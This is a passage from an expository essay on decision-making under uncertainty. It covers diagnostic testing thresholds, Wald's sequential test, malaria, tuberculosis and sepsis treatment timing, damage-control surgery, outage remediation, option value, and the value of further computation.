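The same is true at low probabilities. At a probability of 0.06, a single swab isn't worth taking by itself, but it is worth taking if the doctor will repeat it after a positive result and treat only if both are positive. Allowing up to two swabs widens the range of probabilities in which the doctor should start testing, from 0.079–0.583 to 0.050–0.754.

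All this depends heavily on the two swabs being independent. At 0.7, an independent second swab would miss 10% of the infections that the first one missed. If it missed more than about 22%, the plan would no longer be worthwhile. Böttcher and Felder also assume independence in their work on sequences of tests, and list this as a limitation, since manufacturers usually report how each test performs alone.

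A doctor using more than one test can require every result to be positive before treating, which avoids unnecessary treatment and suits patients who probably don't have the disease. Or she can treat after any positive result, which misses fewer cases and suits patients who probably do. The order of the tests doesn't change what she learns by the end, but it affects the cost of testing, because a well-chosen first test often makes the second unnecessary.

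One of their examples is prostate cancer, with two blood tests. One measures the proportion of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) that circulates freely and detects 91% of cancers, but is negative for only 40% of healthy men. The other measures a protein called hK2. It detects only 51% of cancers but is negative for 78% of healthy men. If the treatment threshold is 0.26 and each test costs a hundredth of the benefit of treatment, the best plan changes with the probability of cancer:

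| Probability of cancer | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | Neither test nor treat |
| 0.12 to 0.27 | hK2 first, then PSA if positive; treat if both are positive |
| 0.27 to 0.44 | PSA alone |
| 0.44 to 0.63 | PSA first, then hK2 if negative; treat if either is positive |
| Above 0.63 | Treat without testing |

The first of these testing plans starts with hK2 because it gives fewer positive results, so fewer men need the second test. Böttcher and Felder add that a German man's chance of developing prostate cancer over ten years is only 6.7% even at 75. That is below the range, so on these figures doctors should not screen the general population with either test. The accuracy figures come from men who already had raised PSA, and the tests may be less accurate in other men. PSA and hK2 are also closely related proteins, so the two tests may well be wrong about the same men.

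### Wald's sequential test

If the patient whose probability of infection starts at 0.7 has a negative swab and then a positive one, the probability falls to 0.57. This is still inside the testing range, so if swabs really were independent, the doctor should take a third. With a long run of observations, listing every possible sequence of results in advance is impractical, so one needs a rule to apply after each result.

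Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, devised such a rule during the Second World War and published it in 1945. His sequential probability ratio test decides between two hypotheses. After each observation, one calculates how many times more probable all the results so far would be on the first hypothesis than on the second. One accepts the first hypothesis if this ratio reaches an upper bound, accepts the second if it falls to a lower bound, and otherwise makes another observation. The bounds depend on the errors one is willing to risk. If α is the acceptable probability of wrongly accepting the first hypothesis, and β that of wrongly accepting the second, then approximately

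Upper bound = (1 − β) / α

Lower bound = β / (1 − α)

Suppose a clinic tries rapid test kits from a new batch one by one on samples that contain streptococcus. A kit from a bad batch misses the bacteria 30% of the time, and one from a good batch 10%. Each miss multiplies the ratio in favour of "bad" by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and each detection multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78. If the clinic accepts a 5% risk of either error, it stops testing when the ratio rises above 19 or falls below 1/19. It sends the batch back after three misses in a row, which bring the ratio to 27. Twelve detections in a row bring the ratio below 1/19, so the clinic keeps the batch, though it needs 17 detections if there has been one miss.

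The clinic would need an average of about 23 kits to accept a good batch or 17 to reject a bad one, by Wald's approximations. If it fixed the number in advance, it would need about 40 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The proof requires independent observations and exactly two hypotheses. If the kits really miss 20% of the time, neither hypothesis is true and the 5% error rates no longer mean much.

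Wald's bounds come from tolerable error rates and the doctor's limits come from benefits, harms and costs, but the two rules have the same form. Wald and Wolfowitz based their proof on someone who pays a fixed price for each observation and suffers a loss for each mistake. They showed that she should keep observing exactly as long as her probability stays between two fixed limits. If the doctor could take as many independent swabs as she liked, her lower limit would be slightly below 0.050 and her upper limit slightly above 0.754.

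### Malaria in Burkina Faso

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the model to patients with fever at rural clinics, using data from earlier studies of 5,220 patients. At the time, the World Health Organization advised clinics to test every such patient. The study measures benefit and harm in deaths. It estimates that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of children under five who have it and 0.14% of older patients, and assumes that the drug kills one patient in 10,000, a rate that is probably too high. These figures put the treatment threshold at 0.3% for children under five and 7.1% for older patients.

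The table gives the results before money comes in. The limits differ between seasons because the test's accuracy does.

| Patient | Probability that malaria is causing the fever | Testing range | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5, dry season | 3.2% | 0.08% to 3.1% | Treat without testing |
| Under 5, rainy season | 63.1% | 0.2% to 3.2% | Treat without testing |
| 5 or over, dry season | 1.7% | 1.8% to 89.9% | Neither test nor treat |
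| 5 or over, rainy season | 25.1% | 3.0% to 60.9% | Test |

The model therefore agrees with the guidelines for only one group out of four. The rainy-season result for young children is the most convincing, because 63% is too far above the range for any plausible correction to change the result. In both dry-season rows, the probability is only 0.1 percentage points outside the range, so a slightly different estimate of the drug's risk would reverse the advice.

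Taking costs into account changes the advice for older patients. The standard drug cost about €2 per adult. If preventing a death is worth €3,150, the highest value in the study, the treatment threshold for adults rises from 7.1% to 52.5%. In the rainy season, testing an adult is then worth at most €0.64 but costs €0.71, so the clinic should neither test nor give the standard drug. An older combination of drugs cost €0.14 and was just as effective in the area. Its treatment threshold was 10.3%, so the clinic should give it to feverish adults in the rainy season without testing.

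The study leaves out nonfatal illness and lost working days, and it applies only where malaria is very common. It also warns that reaching the threshold for malaria doesn't rule out other illnesses. A feverish baby who is breathing fast may need an antibiotic for pneumonia as well.

### Whether doctors follow thresholds

*How do physicians decide to treat* tested whether doctors' decisions match the model. It surveyed 41 people, 39 of them practising physicians, about six imaginary patients. Three might have had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), and three were at risk of a relapse of acute myeloid leukaemia. Each condition had a base case, a case in which treatment did more good relative to its harm, and a case in which it did less. Before each base case, the survey gave participants the probability of embolism or relapse above which treatment was justified.

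| Share who would treat | Lower threshold | Base case | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 100% | 98% | 39% |
| Leukaemia | 88% | 66% | 20% |

As the model predicts, fewer doctors treated as the threshold rose. But the probability was above the threshold in all six cases in the study's calculations, so someone who followed expected utility exactly would have treated every patient. In the higher-threshold leukaemia case, 33 of the 41 doctors did not treat. The doctors responded to the balance of benefit and harm, but many wanted to be much surer than the formula required. They had seen the calculated thresholds for the base cases, and 71% said they were familiar with the principles of decision analysis, so arithmetic errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

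The study compared two other models. One uses the same formula but replaces benefit and harm with the doctor's regret at failing to treat a sick patient and at treating a healthy one. The other combines these regrets with the objective figures, on the theory that people decide partly by intuition and partly by calculation. This combined model fitted the answers best overall. In the higher-threshold leukaemia case, it matched the answers of 40 of the 41 participants, while expected utility matched 8. However, the comparison was somewhat uneven, because the regret figures came from the participants during the survey, while the expected utility model used only published data. The sample was also small, and the participants were not treating real patients.

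*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) extends the combined model to tests. Two doctors with the same evidence can have different testing ranges because they dread different mistakes. A doctor who went entirely by intuition would have no use for a test, because in this model an intuitive decision depends only on comparing the regrets, not on how probable the disease is.

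### Tuberculosis and the gap between doctors and the formula

The gap between calculated and intuitive treatment thresholds is especially wide for tuberculosis. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023), de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues review the five studies they found that estimated a treatment threshold for the disease. Calculations for pulmonary tuberculosis mostly put the threshold at a 2% to 3% probability of disease. When asked directly, most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, the intuitive threshold was 52.5%, while the threshold calculated from published risks was 2.7%.

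Doctors lower their thresholds for sicker patients, as they should. In one study, doctors made decisions about imaginary patients who had HIV and might also have tuberculosis. The thresholds calculated from their decisions were 79.6% for hospital patients who were stable and 3.4% for those who were not.

One explanation for the gap is that doctors combine the risks incorrectly. When the Rwandan health workers estimated the risks of the disease and the drugs separately, putting their estimates into the formula gave a threshold of 2.8%, almost the same as the published figures did. So the disagreement comes from how people get from the separate risks to a threshold, not from exaggerated fears about side effects. Many seem to find a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. Including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold to 11.9%, still far below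 52.5%.

De Rooij and colleagues favour another explanation, that the formula omits real harms. Treating everyone with a 3% chance of tuberculosis would mean treating about 97 people without the disease for every three who have it, and clinics with few staff and little money could not cope. A patient with a 5% chance of tuberculosis also probably has something else, which the doctor should look into first. De Rooij and colleagues think expected utility might match doctors' intuitions if it counted all this.

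Anyone who adds harms to the formula until it agrees with doctors can no longer use it to check whether the doctors are wrong. Each added harm needs its own estimate. Clinic capacity can be measured, but a doctor's reluctance to be responsible for causing a death is not obviously a reason to leave the patient untreated.

Asking people to weigh the harms explicitly doesn't settle where the threshold should be either. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, groups of postgraduate students listed and weighed the harms of each kind of mistake. For drug-resistant tuberculosis they arrived at a threshold of about 50%, but students' decisions about imaginary patients implied 36%. Two groups considering when to change a patient's HIV drugs arrived at 24% and 46%, although the second lowered its figure to 42% when it repeated the exercise.

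### Guessed probabilities

A threshold is of little use if the doctor can't tell which side of it her patient is on. Boyles and colleagues count at least 12 published formulas for estimating the probability of tuberculous meningitis from symptoms and basic tests. The formulas distinguish patients with the disease from those without it well where they were developed, but their performance varies in new places, partly because the mix of patients is different.

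Still, the doctor often doesn't need a precise figure. With the sore throat, she should take a swab at any probability from 0.079 to 0.583, so it makes no difference whether she says 0.2 or 0.3. Small errors near a limit also do little harm, because the two choices there are almost equally good. If she puts the probability at 0.55 when the evidence supports 0.65, she takes a swab instead of treating at once, and the patient is 0.16 units worse off on average. But if she puts it at 0.05 when the evidence supports 0.3, she sends the patient home instead of taking a swab, and the average loss is 1.68 units. The model therefore works with rough estimates, but not if the doctor fails to think of the disease.

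### Different values and double counting

Djulbegovic and colleagues use a term for how the patient weighs harms to address the remaining objection, that no single threshold can suit patients who want different things. Their reformulation also corrects what they consider a common misuse of the model.

Djulbegovic and colleagues use the example of patients who have finished six to twelve months of treatment for a blood clot and must decide whether to continue with an anticoagulant, rivaroxaban. In a trial, clots recurred in 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, so the drug prevented about 81% of recurrences. They put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%.

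Someone might treat "another clot" as the disease and calculate the probability of it that would justify the drug. The harm is 0.048, and the benefit is the reduction in clots, 0.812 × 0.071, which gives a threshold of 83%. This is absurdly high, because the risk of another clot has been counted twice, once as the probability of disease and again in the benefit of treatment. The patient's tendency to form clots is already certain. The sensible question is how high her risk of recurrence must be for the drug to prevent more harm than it causes:

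Recurrence threshold = v × (added risk of bleeding) / (share of recurrences prevented)

Here v is how bad the patient considers a major bleed compared with another clot. If she thinks they are equally bad, v is 1 and the threshold is 0.048 / 0.812 = 5.9%. Most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and their threshold is 0.3%. Two patients with the same 3% risk of another clot can therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

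This answers the objection about values if the doctor asks the patient. It does less to reconcile the formula with practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that their range of 0.3% to 5.9% fits existing guidelines, but the guideline figures they cite are 3%, 15% and 30% for low, intermediate and high risk. Only the first is in the range, and all three are five-year risks, while the trial lasted six to twelve months. They also acknowledge that clinicians don't widely use the model at the bedside.

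Their formula, like Pauker and Kassirer's, covers one disease and one treatment at a time. A patient with suspected tuberculous meningitis may instead have a bacterial, viral or fungal infection. Boyles and colleagues point out that a test can therefore be worth doing even when the probability of tuberculosis is above the testing range, because a positive result may let the doctor stop other drugs, and some tests also show whether the bacteria are resistant to one of the main treatments. At that probability, though, the doctor should start treating for tuberculosis even if the test is negative.

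## Acting before the cause is known

So far, the 0.2 units deducted for the swab have included a small fixed amount for delay. When an illness is progressing quickly, delay should be counted separately. Suppose the patient is getting worse, so the benefit of treating an infection is 8 units now but falls by 1 unit with every hour of waiting. The 0.2 units now cover only money and discomfort, and the probability of infection is again 0.3.

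If the result takes two hours, the drug will be worth only 6 units to an infected patient by the time she gets it. Testing first then scores 0.27 × 6 − 0.14 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.14, which is still more than the 1.0 for treating at once. If an equally accurate swab takes four hours, the drug will be worth 4 units and testing first will score 0.60, so the doctor should treat without waiting.

Without any delay, testing was 0.68 units better than treating at once. Each hour of waiting reduces that advantage by 0.27 units, because the delay hurts only the 27 patients in every hundred who are infected and will test positive. The advantage is therefore gone after about two and a half hours. A real illness may not worsen at a steady rate, though. If the drug worked equally well for three hours and then stopped working, waiting two hours for a test would do no harm, but waiting four would make treatment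 useless.

### Treating now and stopping later

These sums assume that a patient who starts the drug will finish it. But the doctor could take the swab, give the first dose immediately, and stop the drug if the swab is negative. Suppose a healthy patient who stops early loses 0.5 units instead of 2, and an infected patient whose swab is wrongly negative gets no benefit from the few doses she took.

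| | Patients per hundred | Units each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive swab | 27 | +8 | +216 |
| Infected, negative swab | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy, positive swab | 14 | −2 | −28 |
| Healthy, negative swab | 56 | −0.5 | −28 |

The total is 160 units per hundred patients, or 1.40 per patient after subtracting 0.20 for the swab. This is better than treating everyone (1.0) or waiting two hours for the result (1.14). The doctor can begin treatment while she finishes the diagnosis because she starts with a step she can reverse.

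How well this plan works depends on how much of the treatment's harm a patient avoids by stopping early. If a healthy patient who stopped early still lost 1.2 units, the plan would be hardly better than treating everyone. If she lost the full 2 units, the plan would score only 0.56, because stopping would help nobody and would deprive the three missed patients of treatment. Removing an appendix is an example, because the surgery cannot be undone if the laboratory finds that the appendix was healthy.

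### Option value

An irreversible step prevents people from using what they learn later to revise the decision, a drawback that is easy to overlook. The economists Arrow and Fisher analysed this drawback for decisions about developing land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in the same year.

Suppose that developing a valley gains 10 units if the valley holds nothing rare and loses 6 if it holds something rare, and that the two are equally likely. A survey will show which is true within a year, and waiting for it would lower the gain from development from 10 to 9. Developing now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 units, compared with 0 for leaving the valley alone. Waiting, and then developing only if the survey finds nothing rare, is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 units, so the owner should wait.

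An owner who forgot about the survey would expect to make next year's decision with today's beliefs, and would value waiting at only 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 6 = 1.5 units. With the survey, waiting is worth 4.5 units. The 3-unit difference is the option value, the worth of keeping the choice open until the information comes. (Economists often call it "quasi-option value", because "option value" also has a meaning connected with risk aversion.) Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The value of information here is 2.5 units, since an owner with no prospect of a survey would develop now and get 2.

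The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The source of the information matters too. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If the owner could learn what the valley holds only by starting to dig, waiting would teach her nothing, and she might do better to develop one corner to find out.

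Whether acting or waiting keeps one's options open depends on which of them risks an irreversible loss. The OECD notes that costs can be irreversible as well as benefits, as when a fishing company buys boats that have no other use. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the environmental idea relates to the theory of such investments. In the valley, waiting keeps both choices available. A patient with a fast-moving infection may lose the chance of recovery while her doctor waits, but she can stop taking a drug, so treatment keeps her options open.

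### Treatment as a test

Treatment can also provide information about the cause, as reinstalling the printer driver did. If a patient gets better on an antibiotic, this is some evidence that she had a bacterial infection. Improvement is weaker evidence when the problem was likely to clear up just as quickly without treatment.

Sore throats usually get better by themselves. Suppose that 80% of infected patients improve within two days of starting the drug, and that 60% of the others improve just as quickly without needing it. Improvement then raises the probability of infection only from 0.3 to 0.36. If just 10% of the others improved that quickly, improvement would raise the probability to 0.77. For the same reason, a treatment that works on many faults is a poor test of which one is present. Restarting a computer fixes so many kinds of problem that a successful restart hardly narrows down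 the cause.

### Suspected sepsis

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*. Doctors look for the cause with a blood culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from the patient's blood. *On-site blood culture incubation shortens the time to knowledge of positivity* reports that final results typically take 48 to 72 hours. A doctor who waited for the results before treating the patient could be far too late.

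The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026) base the time allowed for investigation on how likely sepsis is and whether the patient is in shock (dangerously low blood pressure).

| Patient | Advice on antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Shock, and sepsis at least possible | Give immediately, ideally within one hour |
| No shock, sepsis probable or definite | Give immediately, ideally within one hour |
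| No shock, sepsis possible | Investigate rapidly; if concern about infection persists, give within three hours of first suspicion |
| No shock, infection unlikely | Hold off and monitor closely |

The third row is a stopping rule with a time limit. The doctor has time to look for another explanation, but if she is still unsure when the time runs out, she treats. Shock changes the advice because it makes an untreated infection more dangerous, which lowers the treatment threshold and makes each hour of delay more harmful.

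The campaign rates the certainty of the evidence behind all four rows as very low. Researchers can rarely randomise patients to late antibiotics, so most of the data are observational. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, which followed 29,647 patients, found lower 30-day mortality among those who got timely antibiotics, even after adjusting for symptoms and severity of illness. It also found that symptoms such as fever predicted how soon treatment began, so patients treated early already differed from those treated late, and adjustment may not have removed every difference. *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever*, a systematic review, found that most studies linked delay to more deaths but several did not. The evidence supports treating quickly more strongly than it supports limits of exactly one and three hours.

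Doctors may also disagree about whether a patient's sepsis is "possible" or "probable", and professional societies have objected to rigid time limits when the diagnosis is unclear. The German guideline now allows more time for investigation. Its 2018 edition recommended antibiotics for sepsis with or without shock, ideally within an hour. *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025) keeps the one-hour target for patients in shock. For suspected sepsis without shock, it suggests prompt further tests, and treatment within three hours if sepsis is still suspected. This suggestion is based on expert consensus.

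Starting antibiotics early makes sense partly because doctors can stop them later. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign tells doctors to keep looking for other diagnoses and to end the antibiotics if they find or strongly suspect another cause. This is harder than stopping after a negative throat swab, because a negative blood culture does little to rule out infection. *On-site blood culture incubation* reports that cultures find a pathogen in only up to 30% of cases. Stopping also doesn't undo all the harm. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* warns that unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria, which can harm other patients long afterwards.

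### Damage-control surgery

A surgeon operating on someone with a gunshot wound to the abdomen may find a torn blood vessel and several damaged organs. She can repair everything and close the abdomen, which is called definitive surgery, or she can do damage-control surgery, in which she stops the bleeding, limits contamination from the gut, packs the abdomen and sends the patient to intensive care. She then finishes the repairs once he is warm and his blood is clotting again. She knows the most urgent cause, the bleeding, but leaves much of the remaining work until he is more likely to survive it.

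Harlan Stone described the damage control approach in 1983 for patients whose blood had stopped clotting properly (Godat, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013, *Abdominal damage control surgery and reconstruction*). In his series of 31 patients, 35% of those treated this way died, compared with 93% of those who had definitive surgery, and every survivor had complications (*Predictive factors of mortality in damage control surgery for abdominal trauma*).

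Rotondo and colleagues (1993) named the method in *'Damage control'*. They reviewed the records of 46 patients with penetrating wounds and severe bleeding, and found that just over half survived with either kind of surgery. Among the 22 patients with a major vessel injury and at least two damaged organs, 10 of 13 survived after damage control, but only 1 of 9 after definitive surgery. This result made the method's reputation, but the figures also imply that the less severely injured patients did much worse with damage control. Fewer than half survived, compared with more than four in five after definitive surgery. Surgeons had not assigned the operations at random, so neither comparison shows the effect of the operation itself.

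*Evidence for use of damage control surgery and damage control interventions* (Roberts, Bobrovitz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 cohort studies and three surveys. Only six of the 59 proposed reasons for choosing damage control had evidence that it might improve outcomes. One study that matched patients on 17 characteristics found more complications and deaths after damage control. In another, 12 American trauma centres used it in 33% to 83% of urgent abdominal operations, and mortality did not differ significantly between centres after adjustment.

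The first randomised trial was inconclusive. Harvin, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Damage control laparotomy in trauma*, expected definitive surgery to do better. None of the 18 patients assigned to damage control died within 30 days, while 7 of the 21 assigned to definitive surgery did. But the definitive group had worse injuries and had needed more blood before randomisation, and five of the seven deaths followed a switch to comfort care. After adjusting for injuries and blood, Harvin and colleagues estimated a 66% probability that definitive surgery increased major abdominal complications or death. The trial also excluded patients who were still unstable or needed packing to stop the bleeding, for whom surgeons already agreed on damage control. The argument for stopping early is strongest for those patients, but no trial has tested it on them.

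Damage control also commits the hospital to a second stage, which *Outcomes of damage control laparotomy after trauma in low and middle-income countries* describes as intensive care followed by a planned return to theatre. The paper lists limited intensive care among the problems of poorer countries. A surgeon with no intensive care unit cannot assume that a temporary repair will work as well for her patient as it does in a hospital that has one.

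Surgeons don't always need to plan a second operation in advance. *Abbreviated emergency laparotomy in the non-trauma setting* describes a trial of 232 patients with severe peritonitis, an infection of the lining of the abdomen. Surgeons either planned a second operation from the start or operated again only if the patient's condition required it. Outcomes did not differ significantly, but 94% of patients in the planned group had another operation, compared with 42% in the other group. Unlike many trauma patients, these patients had no packs inside them to remove, so surgeons could wait for signs that another operation was needed.

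### Restoring a computer service

Engineers face a similar choice when a website stops working. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises an engineer in a major outage to make the system work as well as it can before looking for the root cause. It acknowledges that her first response may be to start the search immediately, and tells her to "Ignore that instinct!" because finding the cause doesn't help users if the whole system fails in the meantime. She could instead send traffic from a broken cluster of machines to healthy ones, for example, or switch off some subsystems to lighten the load.

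This advice comes from experienced engineers and hasn't been tested in a trial, but the reasoning is convincing when the first step is easy to undo. An engineer who reroutes traffic can send it back in minutes, but she may never recover a deleted database. This difference also matters when deciding whether an AI agent should ask before acting.

Even so, she needs some diagnosis to choose the right emergency measure. If a certain kind of request is crashing the servers, sending those requests to a healthy cluster will crash that one too. She therefore needs to know whether redirecting the traffic would move the problem with it, though not which line of code is at fault. She may be able to find out by quickly checking what the failing machines have in common.

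### Evidence that early action destroys

The main objection to acting first is that it can remove the evidence needed to find the cause, as antibiotics can in sepsis. *Blood Culture Results Before and After Antimicrobial Administration in Patients With Severe Manifestations of Sepsis* (FABLED Investigators, 2019) compares blood cultures taken from 325 patients before antibiotics and again within two hours of starting them. The first cultures were positive in 31.4% of patients, and the second, taken a median of 70 minutes after treatment began, in 19.4%. The later cultures detected only 52.9% of the infections that the earlier ones had found, or 67.6% when combined with cultures from other parts of the body.

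Because each patient gave samples both before and after antibiotics, differences between patients cannot explain the drop in positive cultures. Such differences could partly explain the result of a larger comparison in *Use of Antimicrobials for Bloodstream Infections in the Intensive Care Unit*, which reports positive cultures in 50.6% of patients sampled before antibiotics and 27.7% of those sampled after. However, 35 patients in that study gave both samples, and of the 20 who were positive before treatment, only 9 were still positive afterwards.

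The plan of treating the sore throat now and stopping later works only if the doctor takes the swab before the first dose. If the first doses reduced the swab's sensitivity by the same proportion as in the FABLED study, it would fall from 90% to about 48%, and the plan's score would fall from 1.40 to 0.38. The doctor would then do better to continue the drug even after a negative result, so she would have no reason to take the swab.

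The objection that acting early can hide the cause is therefore usually about the order of steps, not whether to act. Drawing blood takes minutes, so the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends taking cultures as soon as possible, ideally before antibiotics. *Use of Antimicrobials for Bloodstream Infections* adds that in septic shock, taking cultures must not delay treatment. Early treatment also affects some tests less than others. *PCR-based Sepsis@Quick test is superior in comparison with blood culture* evaluates a test for bacterial genetic material. The test was positive in 47 of 81 patients (58%) who had already had antibiotics and 36 of 63 (57%) who had not, while blood cultures were positive less often in the treated patients.

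Restarting a computer can destroy even more evidence, because it erases the machine's memory. If a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it until the service stops working, restarting brings the service back but erases the data that would have shown which part of the program was responsible. An engineer can avoid this by saving a copy of the memory first, or by taking one faulty machine out of use for study and restarting the rest.

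She can decide whether to spend time on this by comparing expected losses again. Suppose each minute of the outage loses 100 units and saving the memory takes three minutes, a loss of 300. If losing the evidence would add a 20% chance of another 30-minute outage, the expected loss is 0.2 × 3,000 = 600 units, so she should save it. If saving it took ten minutes, the loss would be 1,000 units, and she should restart at once. Evidence that takes little effort to keep should be kept automatically. *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers to preserve logs even while they are rushing to restore service, and Google's *Incident Response* advises teams to keep a working record of what they try. Google found in interviews with incident responders that software engineers on product teams tend to check logs early, so missing logs would delay them almost immediately.

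### Relieving a symptom and removing its cause

Remediation can relieve a symptom while leaving its cause in place. Sending traffic away from a broken cluster gets users their website back but doesn't repair the cluster, and a painkiller eases a sore throat without affecting the bacteria. Antibiotics for sepsis act on the infection, but they may not be enough if there is an abscess that a surgeon needs to drain. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests dealing with such a source early, ideally within six hours of diagnosis, because the patient may seem to be improving while the infection can still grow there.

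Sometimes treating the symptom is enough. A viral sore throat will clear up by itself, so there is little point in identifying the virus. A faulty program may also not be worth repairing. If restarting it every week costs 10 units, and finding and fixing the fault would cost 300, the repair pays for itself only if the program will run for more than 30 weeks. This assumes that the fault isn't getting worse and that the weekly restart doesn't hide a second fault.

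People are more likely to neglect the cause when the symptom was the only thing drawing attention to it. Once the website works again, nobody is complaining, and the engineers have other things to do. The temporary measure may also have used up a reserve without anyone noticing. If one cluster is out of action and the others are carrying its traffic, the service looks normal but has less spare capacity for the next failure. The people who would pay for the repair may also not be those who would suffer if the fault returned.

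As with watching and waiting, someone should therefore set a date to return to the problem and watch a sign that the temporary measure doesn't hide. The engineer can watch the remaining clusters' spare capacity instead of the number of complaints. A doctor who gives the patient a painkiller should tell her to come back if she has trouble swallowing fluids or is no better in a few days, since the painkiller may remove the pain that would otherwise have brought her back.

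## When to stop thinking

A doctor who has every test result may still not know what to do, and the patient gets no better while the doctor thinks. Like gathering new evidence, reasoning about existing evidence takes time and can change a decision.

Suppose the patient whose probability of infection was 0.3 has just had a positive swab. The doctor already knows enough to calculate that the new probability is 0.66, but if she hasn't done the sum, she may guess 0.9 because the swab detects 90% of infections. Doing the sum adds no evidence about the patient's throat, but it corrects her belief. If the drug were harmful enough to have a treatment threshold of 0.8, the correction would also stop her from prescribing it.

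### Why only limited reasoners gain from thinking

The agent in Good's theorem would have had the right figure as soon as she saw the swab. The theorem assumes that her probabilities are already perfectly consistent, so she has no calculations left to do and can gain from new evidence but not from more thinking. In chess, by contrast, a human player can gain from thinking even though nothing on the board is hidden. The rules and the position settle which moves are best, and a perfect reasoner would see them at once, but a human has to think while the clock runs.

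Good drew a related distinction in 1952. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes "Type I" rationality as following the axioms of decision theory regardless of the resources reasoning uses, and "Type II" rationality as taking those resources into account.

A reasoner can be uncertain about something her evidence already settles, because she hasn't finished working it out. Horvitz and colleagues represent this by treating the result of the finished calculation as an unknown quantity. For example, a doctor halfway through calculating the probability of a disease might think the answer is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If she has to act now, she should use the average, 0.3. Finishing the calculation can help only if she would act differently at 0.1 than at 0.5, as she would if her threshold for treatment were 0.2.

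### The value of computation

The value of computation is the expected gain from thinking further, less the cost of the time it takes. If Û(a) is one's present estimate of how good act a is, and Û′(a) is the estimate after more thought, then

Value of computation = E[max_a Û′(a)] − max_a Û(a) − cost of the time

Here E means the average over the possible results of thinking. Apart from the cost term, this is the formula for the value of information, with thoughts in place of test results.

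Suppose someone has to choose between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which she estimates at 9. Further thought will show B to be worth either 12 or 6, with equal chance. If she chooses now, she takes A and gets 10. If she thinks first, she takes B if it turns out to be worth 12 and A otherwise, for an average of 11. Thinking gains her 1 on average, so it is worthwhile only if she values the time it takes at less than 1.

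The gain from more thinking depends on how far her estimate might move. If thinking would show B to be worth either 10.2 or 7.8, she would gain only 0.1. If it would show B to be worth either 9.5 or 8.5, she would gain nothing, because she would take A in either case. Two options that seem almost equal can be very hard to choose between, but more thinking gains little if neither could turn out to be much better than the other.

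Her estimate of 9 is the average of 12 and 6, as it should be, because if she expected further thought to raise her estimate of B on average, she would already have a reason to raise it. To use the formula, she also has to predict what further thought will achieve. People can learn to predict this from similar problems, but they can also get it wrong.

Horvitz and colleagues compare acting now with thinking for various lengths of time, and advise stopping when no length of time has a positive value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 version, which gives a value to each individual computation. This value is the expected improvement in the final decision if the reasoner does that computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all the thinking involved. It therefore shows what to think about as well as when to stop. In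 the example, thinking about A is a waste of time because its worth is already known.

Horvitz and colleagues illustrate their approach with a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing and nobody puts her on a ventilator, her heart may stop. If they are not failing, the ventilator could mean weeks in hospital and a risk of fatal pneumonia. A computer program has to recommend what to do, using a model of 37 linked medical variables. In one version of the problem, an exact answer requires 144 smaller calculations of about 12 seconds each, or nearly half an hour on the computer they used.

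However, the program keeps an upper and a lower bound on the probability it is calculating, and in a typical case the gap between them halves every 36 seconds. Suppose the treatment threshold is 0.2, and after 72 seconds the bounds are 0.30 and 0.55. The final probability must be above the threshold, so the program should recommend the ventilator immediately. In their sample cases, Horvitz and colleagues found that a bound could cross the threshold well before the program had the final figure. They described this work as preliminary, and it did not involve treating patients.

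### Answers that are usable at any time

The program could stop early because it had a usable answer at every moment. Computer scientists call a method like this an anytime algorithm. For example, a route planner can start with any route that works and keep looking for shorter ones. If it showed nothing until it had found the shortest route, a driver who had to set off early would have no route to follow.

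Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, want such methods to give some benefit for any amount of time, to improve steadily, to lose little if someone interrupts them slightly early, and to reach the ideal answer eventually. They work out the best stopping time for a simple case, in which the value of the answer after t seconds rises from 0 towards 1:

Value of the answer = 1 − e^(−kt)

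Here k is how quickly the answer improves. If each second of delay costs c, the reasoner should stop when the next moment of thinking would add only as much as it costs, which happens at

t* = ln(k / c) / k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best thinking time is 9.16 seconds. If each second of delay does twice as much harm (c = 0.08), the best time falls to 2.23 seconds. If c is 0.1 or more, even the first moment of thinking gains no more than the delay loses, so the reasoner should act at once.

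A reasoner can simply stop thinking when the next second isn't worth the time, because each second adds less than the one before. If later seconds could add more, a reasoner who followed this rule might miss a larger gain.

### The one-step rule

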